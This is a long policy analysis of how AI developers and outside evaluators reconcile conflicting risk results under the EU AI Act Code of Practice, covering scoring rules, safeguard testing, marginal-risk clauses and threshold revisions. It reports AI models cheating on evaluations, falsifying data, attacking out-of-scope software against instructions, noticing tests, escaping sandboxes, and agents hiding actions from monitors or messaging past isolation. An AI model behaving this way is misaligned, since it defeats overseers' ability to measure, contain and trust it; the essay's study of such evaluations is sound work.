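The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same set of runs. The first interval does not reach 71 hours because it accounts for sampling error but not for a different scoring rule. Under the usual rule, the model was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

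The best rule for scoring cheating depends on the purpose of the test. To learn whether a model could do a software engineer's job, an evaluator should count cheating as failure, because an employer wants the work done properly. But a model that finds hidden answers has shown some skill at getting round controls, which matters for other risks. Excluding the cheating attempts is not necessarily neutral, because in this case it removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks.

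AISI also found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Evaluators must decide how to score refusals too. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) points out that OpenAI counted Astra's refusals as successes when it measured dangerous abilities, assuming the model could have done what it declined to do. Suppose a model solves 50 tasks out of 100, fails 30 and refuses 20. Its score is 50% if refusals count as failures, 62.5% if they are left out and 70% if they count as successes. OpenAI's choice is the cautious one, but an evaluator that counted refusals as failures would report a much lower score for the same behaviour.

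### The scenario

Two tests of GPT-6 Astra gave opposite results on whether it behaves better or worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's past work and simulated how each model would have handled the final step. Its monitoring system flagged severe misbehaviour, such as deleting data or bypassing security controls without permission, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that Astra is better aligned and better at staying within its authorised scope.

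In September 2026, AISI reported that Astra had attacked out-of-scope software without being asked in 29.2% of runs of a simulated security test. The figure was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which are meant to block such attacks, were off. AISI used difficult challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be available by accident. AISI considers the main limitation to be that the model may have noticed it was in a simulation and behaved differently.

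Both findings can be true. OpenAI measured how often a model misbehaves across ordinary work, and AISI measured what it does under pressure in a rare situation. Suppose one coding task in 10,000 resembles AISI's scenario. OpenAI's sample would contain about five such tasks, and at the rate AISI found, Astra would attack in one or two of them. OpenAI could easily miss those attacks among the other flags, even though one real attack might do more harm than all the other flagged behavior combined.

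Small changes to the instructions can also affect the results. In an earlier round that OpenAI describes in the system card, AISI saw the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. A developer could use this to explain why its own tests, with clearer instructions, found less of the behaviour. It would then have to show that its customers write equally clear instructions.

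OpenAI deserves credit for publishing AISI's finding. But the list of key safety points at the start of the card omits that finding and includes OpenAI's own, more favourable comparison, so someone who read only the opening would not know that the two tests disagreed.

### Judgement about the same evidence

OpenAI and Apollo Research drew different conclusions from similar results. In Apollo's simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo still said that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment. It had only three days to test, and in 41% to 51% of samples at the two highest reasoning settings, Astra wrote that it might be in a test. OpenAI also treats awareness of testing as a limitation, but concludes that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor.

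The disagreement is about how well behaviour in a test predicts behaviour elsewhere. OpenAI's best evidence is that severe flags were still about 57% less common on tasks where neither model mentioned being tested. That helps, but a model can recognise a test without saying so.

METR's June post contains another judgement on which reasonable people could reach the opposite view. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour quite openly, and METR found this somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect more dangerous tendencies. METR added that a large fall in visible misbehaviour in later models could worry it more, since those models might have learned to hide it. By that reasoning, the fall from 73 flags to 34 might be good or bad news. The developer and the evaluator can find such disagreements early if each writes down, before the test, what they would conclude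 from a high, middling or low result.

Agreement between internal and external results also needs checking. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. But METR's own measurement was unreliable, so it relied partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI, and its conclusion is not a fully independent confirmation.

### An invented reconciliation statement

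A reconciliation statement lists each cause of a difference and the size of its effect. In an invented example, a developer tests its model on 200 cyber tasks and reports a score of 40%. An outside evaluator uses the same tasks and reports 62%.

The two teams compare their set-ups and find four differences. The evaluator put more work into prompts and agent software, tested a newer version of the model and switched off the safeguards. It also used a stricter scoring rule, which rejects solutions that exploit faults in the test. The developer reruns the test with different combinations of these settings and prepares the following statement.

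| | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Internal score | 40 |
| More elicitation | +12 |
| Newer version | +4 |
| Safeguards off | +8 |
| Stricter scoring | −2 |
| Unexplained | 0 |
| External score | 62 |

Some of these lines are more certain than others. The scoring effect is exact for these attempts, because the developer applied both rules to the same saved work and the stricter one rejected four solutions. The effect of the newer version could be chance. If the newer version solved 20 tasks that the older one failed, but failed 12 that the older one solved, the net gain is eight tasks, or four points, with a 95% interval of about −1.5 to +9.5, which includes zero. The developer should repeat both runs before telling anyone that the update made the model more capable.

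### Why the order matters

The developer could have divided the effects of elicitation and safeguards differently. With the older version and its own scoring rule, it got these scores:

| | Safeguards on | Safeguards off |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's elicitation | 40% | 45% |
| Evaluator's elicitation | 49% | 60% |

Improving elicitation and switching off the safeguards together add 20 points. If the developer improves elicitation first, that adds nine points and switching off the safeguards adds 11. If it switches off the safeguards first, that adds five points and improving elicitation adds 15. Each change has a larger effect when it is made second, because switching off the safeguards lets the model attempt more tasks and better elicitation helps it finish them.

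Improving elicitation first makes the developer's own testing look less weak. A bank should fix the order in advance, but the division is still arbitrary. Averaging over both orders treats the two causes alike. It gives elicitation (9 + 15) ÷ 2 = 12 points and the safeguards (11 + 5) ÷ 2 = 8, which are the figures in the statement. The other two changes have the same effect in every order in this example.

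With more causes, the developer averages each one's effect over every possible order. Game theorists call the result the Shapley value. For a cause i among n causes, it is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S + i) − v(S)].

S is any set of causes other than i, |S| is the number of causes in it, and v(S) is the score after the developer has made only the changes in S. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the changes in S come before i. The last bracket is the effect of adding cause i after the changes in S. The sum covers every S, including the empty set.

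Four causes can be ordered in 24 ways, but the developer needs only 16 test set-ups, because many orders include the same combinations of causes. Eight causes would need 256 set-ups. For a test as expensive as Zero Energy, 16 set-ups with 12 runs each would cost about $32,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median of $168 per run, which a large developer can afford. If there are too many combinations to test, the developer can average over a random sample of orders.

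The averages divide a gap fairly among its causes, but they don't predict what will happen if the developer changes one setting. In the example, switching the safeguards back on would lower the external score by 11 points, from 62% to 51%, not by the eight points in the statement. A developer making a decision about a particular set-up should use the score from that set-up.

### An unexplained remainder

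Suppose instead that the evaluator had reported 67% and the developer still got 62% after copying all four settings. The remaining five points need a separate line. If the developer adds them to "elicitation" because that seems the most likely cause, nobody will look for the real one.

Both teams should first repeat their runs to see how much the score varies by chance. Then each can run the other's complete test package. If the evaluator's package gives 67% when either team runs it, the cause is something in the package that the teams have not noticed. If the evaluator gets 67% with either package, the teams may have different access to the model, such as a different version or a tighter limit on requests. They should also read the attempts at tasks that the model solved in only one team's runs.

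If the gap persists, the developer should use the higher score for its decision and allow for the unknown cause in its safety margin. Using the average, 64.5%, would be right only if the two teams were equally likely to be mistaken. Errors in a test run usually make the score too low and seldom make it too high, unless the answers have leaked or the scoring is faulty.

AISI's results for Astra contain a gap of this kind. OpenAI reported 60 attacks in 499 runs in its system card, a rate of 12%. Later that month, AISI published a rate of 29.2%, more than twice as high. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference unless the later sample was very small. The later figure counts only completed attacks, which should make it lower. AISI may have tested a different version or changed the scenarios, but the system card came first, so OpenAI could not have explained the later figure there. Readers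 therefore have two official figures for how often Astra misbehaves in such tests.

### What the result means for a tier at 50%

Suppose the developer in the example has set its next systemic risk tier at 50% and uses a safety margin of eight points. It added the margin to its own score of 40%, got 48%, and concluded that the model was below the tier. The external score is 62%, and although the developer has now explained every point of the difference, the explanation does not bring the model back below the tier.

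The developer can leave out a line of the statement only if the setting it describes is irrelevant to the risk. Elicitation is relevant because Appendix 3.2 of the Code requires developers to at least match the efforts of the attackers in their scenarios. The newer version is relevant if the developer intends to release it. The stricter scoring rule already lowers the external score, so the developer cannot subtract its effect again.

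Tiers under the Code refer to capabilities, so the developer should compare the tier with the score measured without safeguards. It can then use the safeguards to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. If it also used them to lower the capability score, it would count them twice. Even with safeguards on, the newer version scores 51%. The older version with safeguards on would score 47% under the evaluator's elicitation and the stricter rule, but the eight-point margin would raise that to 55%.

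The developer should therefore treat the model as having reached the tier. The developer also has evidence that its margin is too small, because weak elicitation alone lowered the measured score by 12 points.

### What the Code expects from outside evaluators

A regulator can judge an explanation only if it knows how good the external test was. Under Appendix 3.5 of the Code, both the developer's own staff and qualified independent evaluators must test a model. The requirement for independent evaluators has two exceptions. The first covers models that are similarly safe to, or safer than, a model already assessed as safe. The second applies if the developer searched early for evaluators, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. In that case, the developer must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

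The developer must give evaluators adequate access, information, computing power and time. It must not store or analyse their test runs without permission, because it could otherwise train the model on the test. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most risks and methods. Apollo had three days with Astra. This short period supports Apollo's caution about its results, but it does not prove a breach, because OpenAI also used other evaluators and the appropriate period varies.

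The AI Office is developing a way to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a July 2026 workshop where experts from 19 organisations discussed the AI Office's proposal. An evaluator should have expertise in the risk being evaluated and skill in testing, and the developer should have no managerial, financial or operational influence over the evaluator. Participants asked for clarifications and suggested criteria for scoring financial and management independence. The AI Office says its views may change.

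Such a score would help when the external result is lower than the internal one. An evaluator with little time or poor access will often find less than the developer did, and the developer could present this as independent confirmation that the risk is low. Independence makes an evaluator more believable, but the evaluator can still miss risks if its test is weak.

### What to tell the regulator and the public

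Measure 7.4 requires the developer to include the available external reports and to explain its choice of independent evaluator or justify having none. The developer can include a report without endorsing it, and can disagree with its findings in the same document. Under Measure 7.2, the developer must also say whether and how evaluators' input affected its decision to proceed.

Measure 7.4 requires the developer to provide external reports only as far as existing confidentiality agreements allow, which could weaken its explanation of any difference. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under an agreement that gave OpenAI the right to review and approve its post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but OpenAI could have blocked any that depended on non-public information. METR also warns readers not to treat the test as formal oversight. A developer that wants its explanations believed should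 sign contracts that let the evaluator send its full findings to the AI Office, even if they agree to limit what is published.

The table lists what a good explanation would contain. Some of this goes beyond the Code, which does not require a reconciliation statement.

| Subject | For the regulator | For the public |
|---|---|---|
| Results | Both results with full conditions and raw scores | Both results with the main conditions |
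| Causes | Every line, the method of averaging and the remainder | The size of each main cause and the remainder |
| Evidence | Samples of attempts, including tasks that only one team's model solved | A description of the kinds of task |
| Evaluator | Access, time, payment and contract terms | Who the evaluator was, how long it had and who could edit its text |
| Disagreement | Both sides' reasons in their own words | A short statement that each side has approved |
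| Decision | The score used for the tier, and why | Whether the model reached the tier and what the developer did |

The developer should also mark which lines are facts, such as the version each team tested, and which are choices, such as how each team treated cheating or refusals. Martino Lena objects that the Code lets developers decide which of these choices are worth disclosing. She proposes that the AI Office maintain a public list of the judgements developers have to make, so that it can compare how different companies make them. A regulator could then notice, for example, that one company always picks the scoring rule that gives the lowest estimate.

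A model that the developer uses internally needs a separate explanation. Delaney and colleagues propose that internal-use risk reports examine both misbehaviour by the AI model and misuse by insiders. For each danger, the developer would report on means, motive and opportunity. A model's hacking skill is a means, its tendency to break rules is a motive, and its access to the developer's systems is an opportunity. The developer should reconcile these three factors separately, because a reassuring external result about motive doesn't cancel a worrying one about means.

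Some employees may use versions of the model without the filters that customers get. The 62% score in the example applies to the model those employees use, so in their case the developer cannot present it as the result of an artificial test condition.

### Whether a full explanation is too dangerous to give

Developers can object that a detailed explanation would help competitors and attackers. The evaluator's prompts might show people how to get a model to do dangerous work. A list of tasks that the model solves only with the safeguards off would show attackers which safeguards are worth defeating. The causes of the difference can also reveal trade secrets, such as how the developer improved the newer version.

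Much of this risk comes from the methods rather than the sizes of the effects. A developer can report that elicitation added 12 points without revealing a prompt that anyone could copy, and AISI's headline figures for Astra are useful without attack instructions. But even the numbers can help an attacker a little. A criminal group that sees success keep rising with the computing budget learns that spending more is worthwhile. The developer may reasonably round such a figure or withhold it from the public.

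The objection is much weaker when the developer is telling a regulator. Under Measure 7.7, signatories must give the AI Office the Model Report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. The public summary may leave out details that would weaken safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information. Delaney and colleagues similarly recommend a confidential annex for defences against insiders, since insiders could use a public description as a guide. They consider reports on the AI model's own misbehaviour more suitable for a public summary.

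Brundage and colleagues note that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, possible buyers and security testers under controlled terms. They suggest that a few members of an audit team could read the most sensitive material at the developer's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. A regulator could do the same, which would also reduce the damage if someone broke into the regulator's systems.

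Even justified secrecy can be abused, because the developer usually chooses what to remove and could remove whatever is embarrassing. Brundage and colleagues would let a company correct factual errors in an audit report but not influence its conclusions. The same rule could apply to redactions. The developer would propose them, and the evaluator would publicly confirm that the shortened version still describes the disagreement fairly.

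## Changing the model, the safeguards or the release in order to comply

If a model is still over a limit after the developer has explained an unfavourable result, the developer has to change the model, its safeguards or its release. It may also have to act when its own estimate is more alarming than anything outsiders have found, even though nobody is asking it to.

### When the external requirement is stricter

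In the invented example, 20 people a year try to misuse a model for an attack, 10% of them get past the safeguards, and the model raises their chance of success from 0.1% to 0.5%. This gives an estimate of 0.008 extra attacks a year. If an authority sets a limit of 0.001, the developer must cut its estimate to an eighth. The table shows what each option would have to achieve on its own.

| Option | What it must achieve | Evidence the authority would need |
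|---|---|---|
| Stronger safeguards | The share of attackers who get through falls from 10% to 1.25% | Tests by people with the skill and time of real attackers |
| Restricted access | Attempts fall from 20 to 2.5 a year | How often vetting admits the wrong people and attackers take over accounts |
| Retraining | The chance of success with the model falls from 0.5% to 0.15% | New capability tests with full elicitation |
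| Delay | Somebody uses the time to improve one of these inputs | A dated plan and a new estimate at the end |
| Withdrawal | Nobody can use the model | Confirmation that no copies of the weights are in use elsewhere |
| Contesting the requirement | The authority changes its mind | Reruns that either side can repeat |

Restricted access can increase risk if trusted customers get a version without the usual safeguards. If vetting cut attempts to 2.5 a year but every attacker who passed it had that version, the figure would be 2.5 × 0.004 = 0.01, which is worse than for the original public release. Vetting would have to cut attempts to one every four years to meet the limit. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that developers' biological evaluations concentrate on standard releases and cover trusted access programmes less consistently.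 An authority should therefore ask for a separate estimate for the restricted version.

Retraining can remove an ability or merely hide it. If the developer trains the model to do badly at a dangerous task, the model may score low on ordinary prompts but still do the task well for a determined attacker. The retrained model is also a new version, so the developer cannot rely on the old test results.

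Delay helps only if the people at risk get protection in the meantime. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed a security flaw in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), Brotli's developers had fixed the cause in their source code in February, before anyone knew it created a vulnerability, but had not released a new version. Waiting from February to October would not have protected companies that still ran the old version.

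A developer can quickly withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June, but it cannot recall weights it has already published.

To contest a requirement, a developer needs to know the details. Anthropic said that the June order gave no specific details of the security concern. The EU's procedure is clearer at the start. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that a request for information must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required and the deadline. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can then evaluate the model. The developer should comply while the dispute continues, since disputing whether a limit is sensible does not suspend it.

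### What test could show a rate of 1.25%

If the developer chooses stronger safeguards, it has to show that no more than 1.25% of attackers get through. It could hire testers, give each the time and tools of an attacker in the scenario, and count how many succeed. The next table gives the number of independent testers it would need to be 95% confident that the true success rate is below 1.25%.

| Testers who get through | Testers needed |
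|---|---|
| 0 | 239 |
| 1 | 378 |
| 2 | 502 |

The top row comes from solving 0.9875ⁿ ≤ 0.05, because a safeguard that fails against exactly 1.25% of attackers has a 0.9875 chance of stopping each one. If the developer aims for half the limit as a safety margin, it needs 478 testers, none of whom succeed.

Safeguards that meet the limit can easily fail this test. If the true rate were 0.5%, well below the limit, there would still be about a 70% chance that at least one of the 239 testers would get through. To pass reliably, the developer needs either far better safeguards than the limit requires or a much larger test.

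Each tester represents a whole attack campaign rather than a single request. Testers share tricks, so their results are seldom independent. If 240 people work in teams of ten and the correlation between teammates' results is 0.1, they provide about as much information as 240 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.1) = 126 independent testers. If none of them succeeded, the developer could claim only that the success rate is below about 2.3%. A universal jailbreak published the day after the test could make the result useless.

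The developer can reduce the evidence it needs by combining measures. If restricted access cuts attempts from 20 to 5 a year and the customers keep the safeguards, the permitted failure rate rises to 5%. The developer would then need only 59 testers to try and all fail, plus evidence that there would be only five attempts a year.

Monitoring after release could supply some of that evidence. At a meeting with signatories of the Code on 17 July 2026, the AI Office explained how developers can use an analysis of real usage in their risk assessments. Maiziere (2026), in *Dispatch from Brussels*, reports that the office sees this as a way to complement testing before release, not replace it. In the example, a few months of monitoring would show whether attempts were running well above 20 a year. Checking the safeguards would take much longer, since at 20 attempts a year a failure rate of 1.25%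 means one successful bypass every four years.

### When the developer's own estimate is more worrying

Now suppose the authority requires only that safeguards stop 90% of attackers. The model in the example already meets that requirement, so complying changes none of the inputs to the developer's risk estimate, which is still eight times the developer's own limit.

Measure 4.2 of the Code forbids signatories to proceed with a risk they themselves have found unacceptable, so they cannot lawfully treat the outside result as sufficient. Commitments under the Code are voluntary, but California fines large developers that break their own published frameworks. Banks likewise cannot treat the regulatory minimum as sufficient when their own estimate of the capital they need is higher.

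The developer may also know things that the authority does not, for example from using the model for weeks, reading its failed attempts and watching it try to get round controls. A favourable external test is evidence about what it measured, and the developer's worrying estimate may be based on something else.

A careful developer that is honest about a danger it finds is at a disadvantage, because a competitor that never looked for the danger can release at once. The estimate may also be wrong, so the developer should have its validators check whether it is too high or too low before accepting a long delay. The developer should also tell the authority what the requirement misses, because extending the requirement to all developers would remove the disadvantage.

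### What OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026

The government order against Fable 5 in June 2026 is the clear case of an external requirement. OpenAI and Anthropic held back models or training several times in the second half of the year, but no authority is known to have ordered any of those later decisions.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September after placing it at the Critical level for cyber ability. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full abilities. The threshold came from OpenAI's own framework, but California law required the company to follow that framework once it was published, so the decision was not purely voluntary.

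The August training pause followed the attack on Hugging Face. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) describes how OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning for its next products for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

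On 20 September, another research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and resumed on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that during the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of the research environments. Some got out, spread between systems and connected to the internet, and some exchanged messages despite barriers meant to isolate them. OpenAI then repaired the software, restricted the network further and improved its monitoring.

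This was a serious test, because OpenAI looked for failures and published some of what it found. OpenAI found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, but that doesn't rule out routes that take more effort. OpenAI also judged for itself when it was safe to resume. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another safety evaluator, said that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI told both organisations that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but neither had verified the fixes.

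OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) attributes the decision to internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. This is the clearest example of a company giving up a release because of its own estimate. The account comes from press reports, which do not give the rate of misbehaviour OpenAI would have accepted. By December, AISI had tested a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

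Anthropic made similar decisions, also on its own initiative, after finding that its models had entered three organisations' systems during misconfigured tests. It said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

Regulators may still have influenced the companies without giving orders, because a company that expects questions has a reason to act before they arrive. Both companies had signed the Code, and the Commission's powers took effect on 2 August. Two days earlier, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reported that OpenAI had set out how its safety work matched the Code. But the incidents explain the timing better, since OpenAI announced the August pause before the Commission sent its first formal requests later that month.

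### Anthropic's policy revision

A developer can also close a gap by changing its own limit. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which had committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that, under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy also introduced roadmaps for future safety work and regular reports on risk.

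The case for the change is that one company pausing alone may not make anyone safer. If a competitor is a month behind and less careful, a six-month pause lets it take the lead. The reports could also give outsiders more to examine than a promise Anthropic had never had to keep.

However, the new condition depends on how far ahead Anthropic is, so two identical models with the same safeguards and the same estimate of 0.008 attacks a year would now call for different decisions if Anthropic's lead differed. The revision therefore changed how much risk the company would accept in a close race rather than correcting an estimate of the risk.

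The revision also has limited effect on Anthropic's duties in Europe. The company has signed the Code, and Measure 4.2 contains no exception for developers with close competitors. Anthropic could rely on the new condition in Europe only if it could justify the condition as part of its definition of acceptable risk.

### Clauses about competitors' models

Some frameworks contain a marginal-risk clause, which lets a developer relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a more dangerous model. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 had one. OpenAI promised that before using the clause, it would confirm that the risk had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and check that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

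The AI Office took a position on these clauses at the July meeting. The German trade publication Digital Magazin dates the office's report of the meeting to 3 August. According to Maiziere, a developer may rely on such a clause only in exceptional circumstances and with suitable safeguards on evidence and procedure. He advises companies to read these conditions carefully because they make the clause much narrower than people sometimes assume.

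Summaries of the meeting differ about what the clauses allow. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* refers to developers advancing their models' capabilities in response to a competitor. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* refers to developers changing their approach to safety. These are different decisions, because a developer could match a rival's capabilities while keeping all its safeguards, or weaken its safeguards without changing its model.

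Of these accounts, only Digital Magazin reports that a developer must document which competing model it is comparing its own with and which checks it will still carry out. The magazine also reports that the office has not yet decided how to judge whether a competitor's model is less safe.

### The marginal-risk argument

The argument for these clauses assumes that a competitor has released a model with the same dangerous ability and weaker safeguards. Attackers can switch to that model, so a developer that keeps its own safeguards prevents little harm. Those safeguards also block harmless requests and drive customers to the less careful company. If a developer should judge a release by the harm it adds, it may relax its safeguards in this case.

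The claim about the competitor is hard to prove. A developer can test a competitor's public model but cannot see the competitor's account bans, monitoring or restricted versions. The developer also benefits from finding that the competitor is unsafe. An outside evaluator could test both models in the same way and reduce that conflict of interest.

Attackers may not switch models as easily as the argument assumes, because they may not know that the other model is better for them or may find it harder to use. A second source can also attract people who would not have tried otherwise. But the assumption can hold for a specific technique. Anthropic found that every model it tested could reproduce the demonstration in the Amazon report, which was good evidence that blocking that demonstration on Fable 5 alone would do little.

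Numbers show the main weakness. In the invented example, suppose a competitor's model has no safeguards and raises the chance of success from 0.1% to 0.5%, exactly as the developer's model does. All 20 attackers can use it, so the expected number of successes is 20 × 0.005 = 0.1 a year. The developer's model now adds

20 × f × (0.005 − 0.005) = 0,

whatever share f of attackers gets past its safeguards. It could remove them all and still report no added risk.

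The competitor can make the same calculation, using the developer's unprotected model as its baseline, and also get zero. But without either model there would be 0.02 successes a year. Together the two companies have added 0.08 a year, which is 80 times the limit, and neither company counts any of it. A regulator that accepted both calculations would have no reason to act against either company.

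A safeguard can also stay relaxed after the reason for relaxing it is gone. If the developer lets the failure rate rise to 50% and the competitor then withdraws its model, the developer's model adds 20 × 0.5 × 0.004 = 0.04 attacks a year, forty times the limit. A clause that allows relaxed safeguards should therefore lapse when the competitor withdraws or improves its model, and the developer should be able to restore its old safeguards within days.

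The commercial cost is the strongest part of the argument. Digital Magazin concedes that a single company can hardly keep stricter standards without losing market share, but warns that each exception invites a race to the bottom. A regulator can protect the careful company better by acting against the unsafe model than by letting others copy it. The Commission can act against models on the EU market, but it has less power over a model whose weights anyone can download, and an exceptional case is most plausible there.

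### The "similarly safe or safer" route

The Code uses comparisons in a more disciplined way. A developer can do less work on a new model if it is no more dangerous than a "safe reference model", which has normally been through the Code's full assessment. The developer must know the reference model well and have no reasonable grounds to think that its risk is unacceptable.

Appendix 2 of the Code sets the conditions, which apply to each systemic risk separately. The developer must not foresee a materially different harm scenario for the new model. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. It must also have no known difference from the reference model in design, abilities, tendencies, uses or safeguards that could reasonably be expected to raise the risk.

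A model that qualifies does not need independent outside evaluators. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that the developer does not have to publish summaries of its framework and Model Report for such a model.

This route avoids the worst flaw of marginal-risk clauses, which is that a competitor's unsafe release can serve as the reference. Here the reference must be a model whose risk was acceptable. The developer will usually have to choose one of its own models, because it seldom knows enough about anyone else's.

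Small increases can still add up over several releases, as they can with marginal risk, so the developer should compare every new model with the one that went through the full assessment. It should also consider how people will use the model. In the invented example, a model with the same abilities would double the risk if a lower price attracted twice as many attackers.

### Rebutting the compute presumption

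A developer may argue that the rules for systemic risk should not apply to its model at all. The AI Act presumes that they do if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. A common approximation for language models is

operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where the parameters are the model's weights. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens took about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which puts it over the line.

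Under Article 52 of the Act, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. With the notification, the developer can argue that the model exceptionally does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficiently substantiated, it rejects them and the duties apply.

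The presumption exists because training compute is a rough guide to what a model can do, so the best evidence against it would be about the model's abilities. A developer could show that its model was trained inefficiently and falls well short of the most advanced models on a wide range of tests. Evidence that its filters work well would be less relevant, because filters help to show that a capable model's risk is acceptable, and a developer has to make that case as part of complying with the rules rather than to get an exemption from them.

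A developer can separately argue that its model is not general-purpose. Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) gives the example of a model trained only to transcribe speech. Such a model may meet the compute and language criteria for a general-purpose model, but it falls outside the definition because it cannot competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks.

### Telling a justified revision from a convenient one

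Developers will sometimes be right to change a threshold, test or safeguard, because early thresholds can be badly worded and early tests can be wrong. But a developer gains from a looser limit, much as a bank gains from a lower risk estimate, so outsiders need some way to judge the change.

The AI Act contains a standard that would be useful for judging threshold revisions. When the Commission has, on its own initiative, designated a model as posing systemic risk, the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, but it must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision. Under the same standard, a developer could not revise a threshold if the only new fact was that a model had reached it. A new uplift study would count as a reason, and so would the discovery that a benchmark's tasks do not match the harm scenario.

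A company that rewrites a threshold six months before it tests the next model cannot know how the new wording will affect the result. If it has to make the change after seeing the result, it should apply both versions to the new model and to several older ones, and report every outcome. Anthropic could do this when it rewords its CB-2 threshold for biological weapons, so that readers can see whether the new wording changes the result for any existing model.

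The person who approves the revision should not be responsible for the release. The developer should write down what evidence would make it reverse the change. For example, a developer that loosens a safeguard because attempts are rare can specify how many attempts would lead it to tighten the safeguard again.

A series of threshold revisions is easier to judge than a single one, which may be impossible to judge on its own. Suppose a company has revised its thresholds ten times and loosened them nine times. If honest corrections were equally likely to go either way, nine or more of the ten would loosen the thresholds only about 1% of the time. The company might answer that it deliberately set its first thresholds cautiously, so most corrections would loosen them. That defence is reasonable if the company said so when it set them.

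A developer can loosen its risk limit without revising its written framework, by continuing to test after a bad result and stopping after a good one. Martino Lena points out that developers decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and nobody compels them to disclose these as decisions. The AI Office could detect this selective testing by asking for the date and result of every run, including those the developer discarded.

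By these criteria, Anthropic's February revision was a policy choice about competition, because its stated reason was the position of other companies, not new evidence about what a model could do. That does not make it dishonest, since the company published the new condition. But a later decision to continue under that policy would not be evidence that the risk had fallen.

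## Whether a developer's own estimate should settle compliance

Under the EU Code and the US state laws, a developer's own estimate already largely determines whether it complies, because the developer usually also sets the limit. The case for this is that developers know their models best, fixed rules go out of date, and oversight can correct any bias. Each of these claims is partly true, but together they support using the estimate as evidence more than letting it settle compliance.

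### What developers know

A developer has the training data, the internal test results and the usage records, and its staff may use a model for weeks before outsiders see it. Outside evaluators rarely get comparable access. Apollo Research, for example, had three days with GPT-6 Astra.

The risk from a model depends partly on people the developer knows little about. The developer can test its safeguards and partly measure how much the model helps an attacker, but it mostly has to guess how many attacks people will attempt. If it assumes 20 attempts a year and the true number is 200, its risk estimate will be ten times too low, however well it understands the model.

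A government could supply a figure for attempts from its own intelligence, some of which would be secret, but the result would then be a joint estimate rather than the developer's own. Developers can also be wrong about their own systems. METR and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses when they reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in 2026.

### Rules that go out of date

Regulators complain that their rules become outdated. In a 2026 press release from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, its chair, Ho Nieh, said the agency's regulations "have not kept pace with new technologies and our energy needs". AI changes faster than reactors do. AISI expected its Zero Energy network to withstand every model released in 2026, but two models had broken into it by December. Once several models always pass a test, it can no longer show which of them is the most capable.

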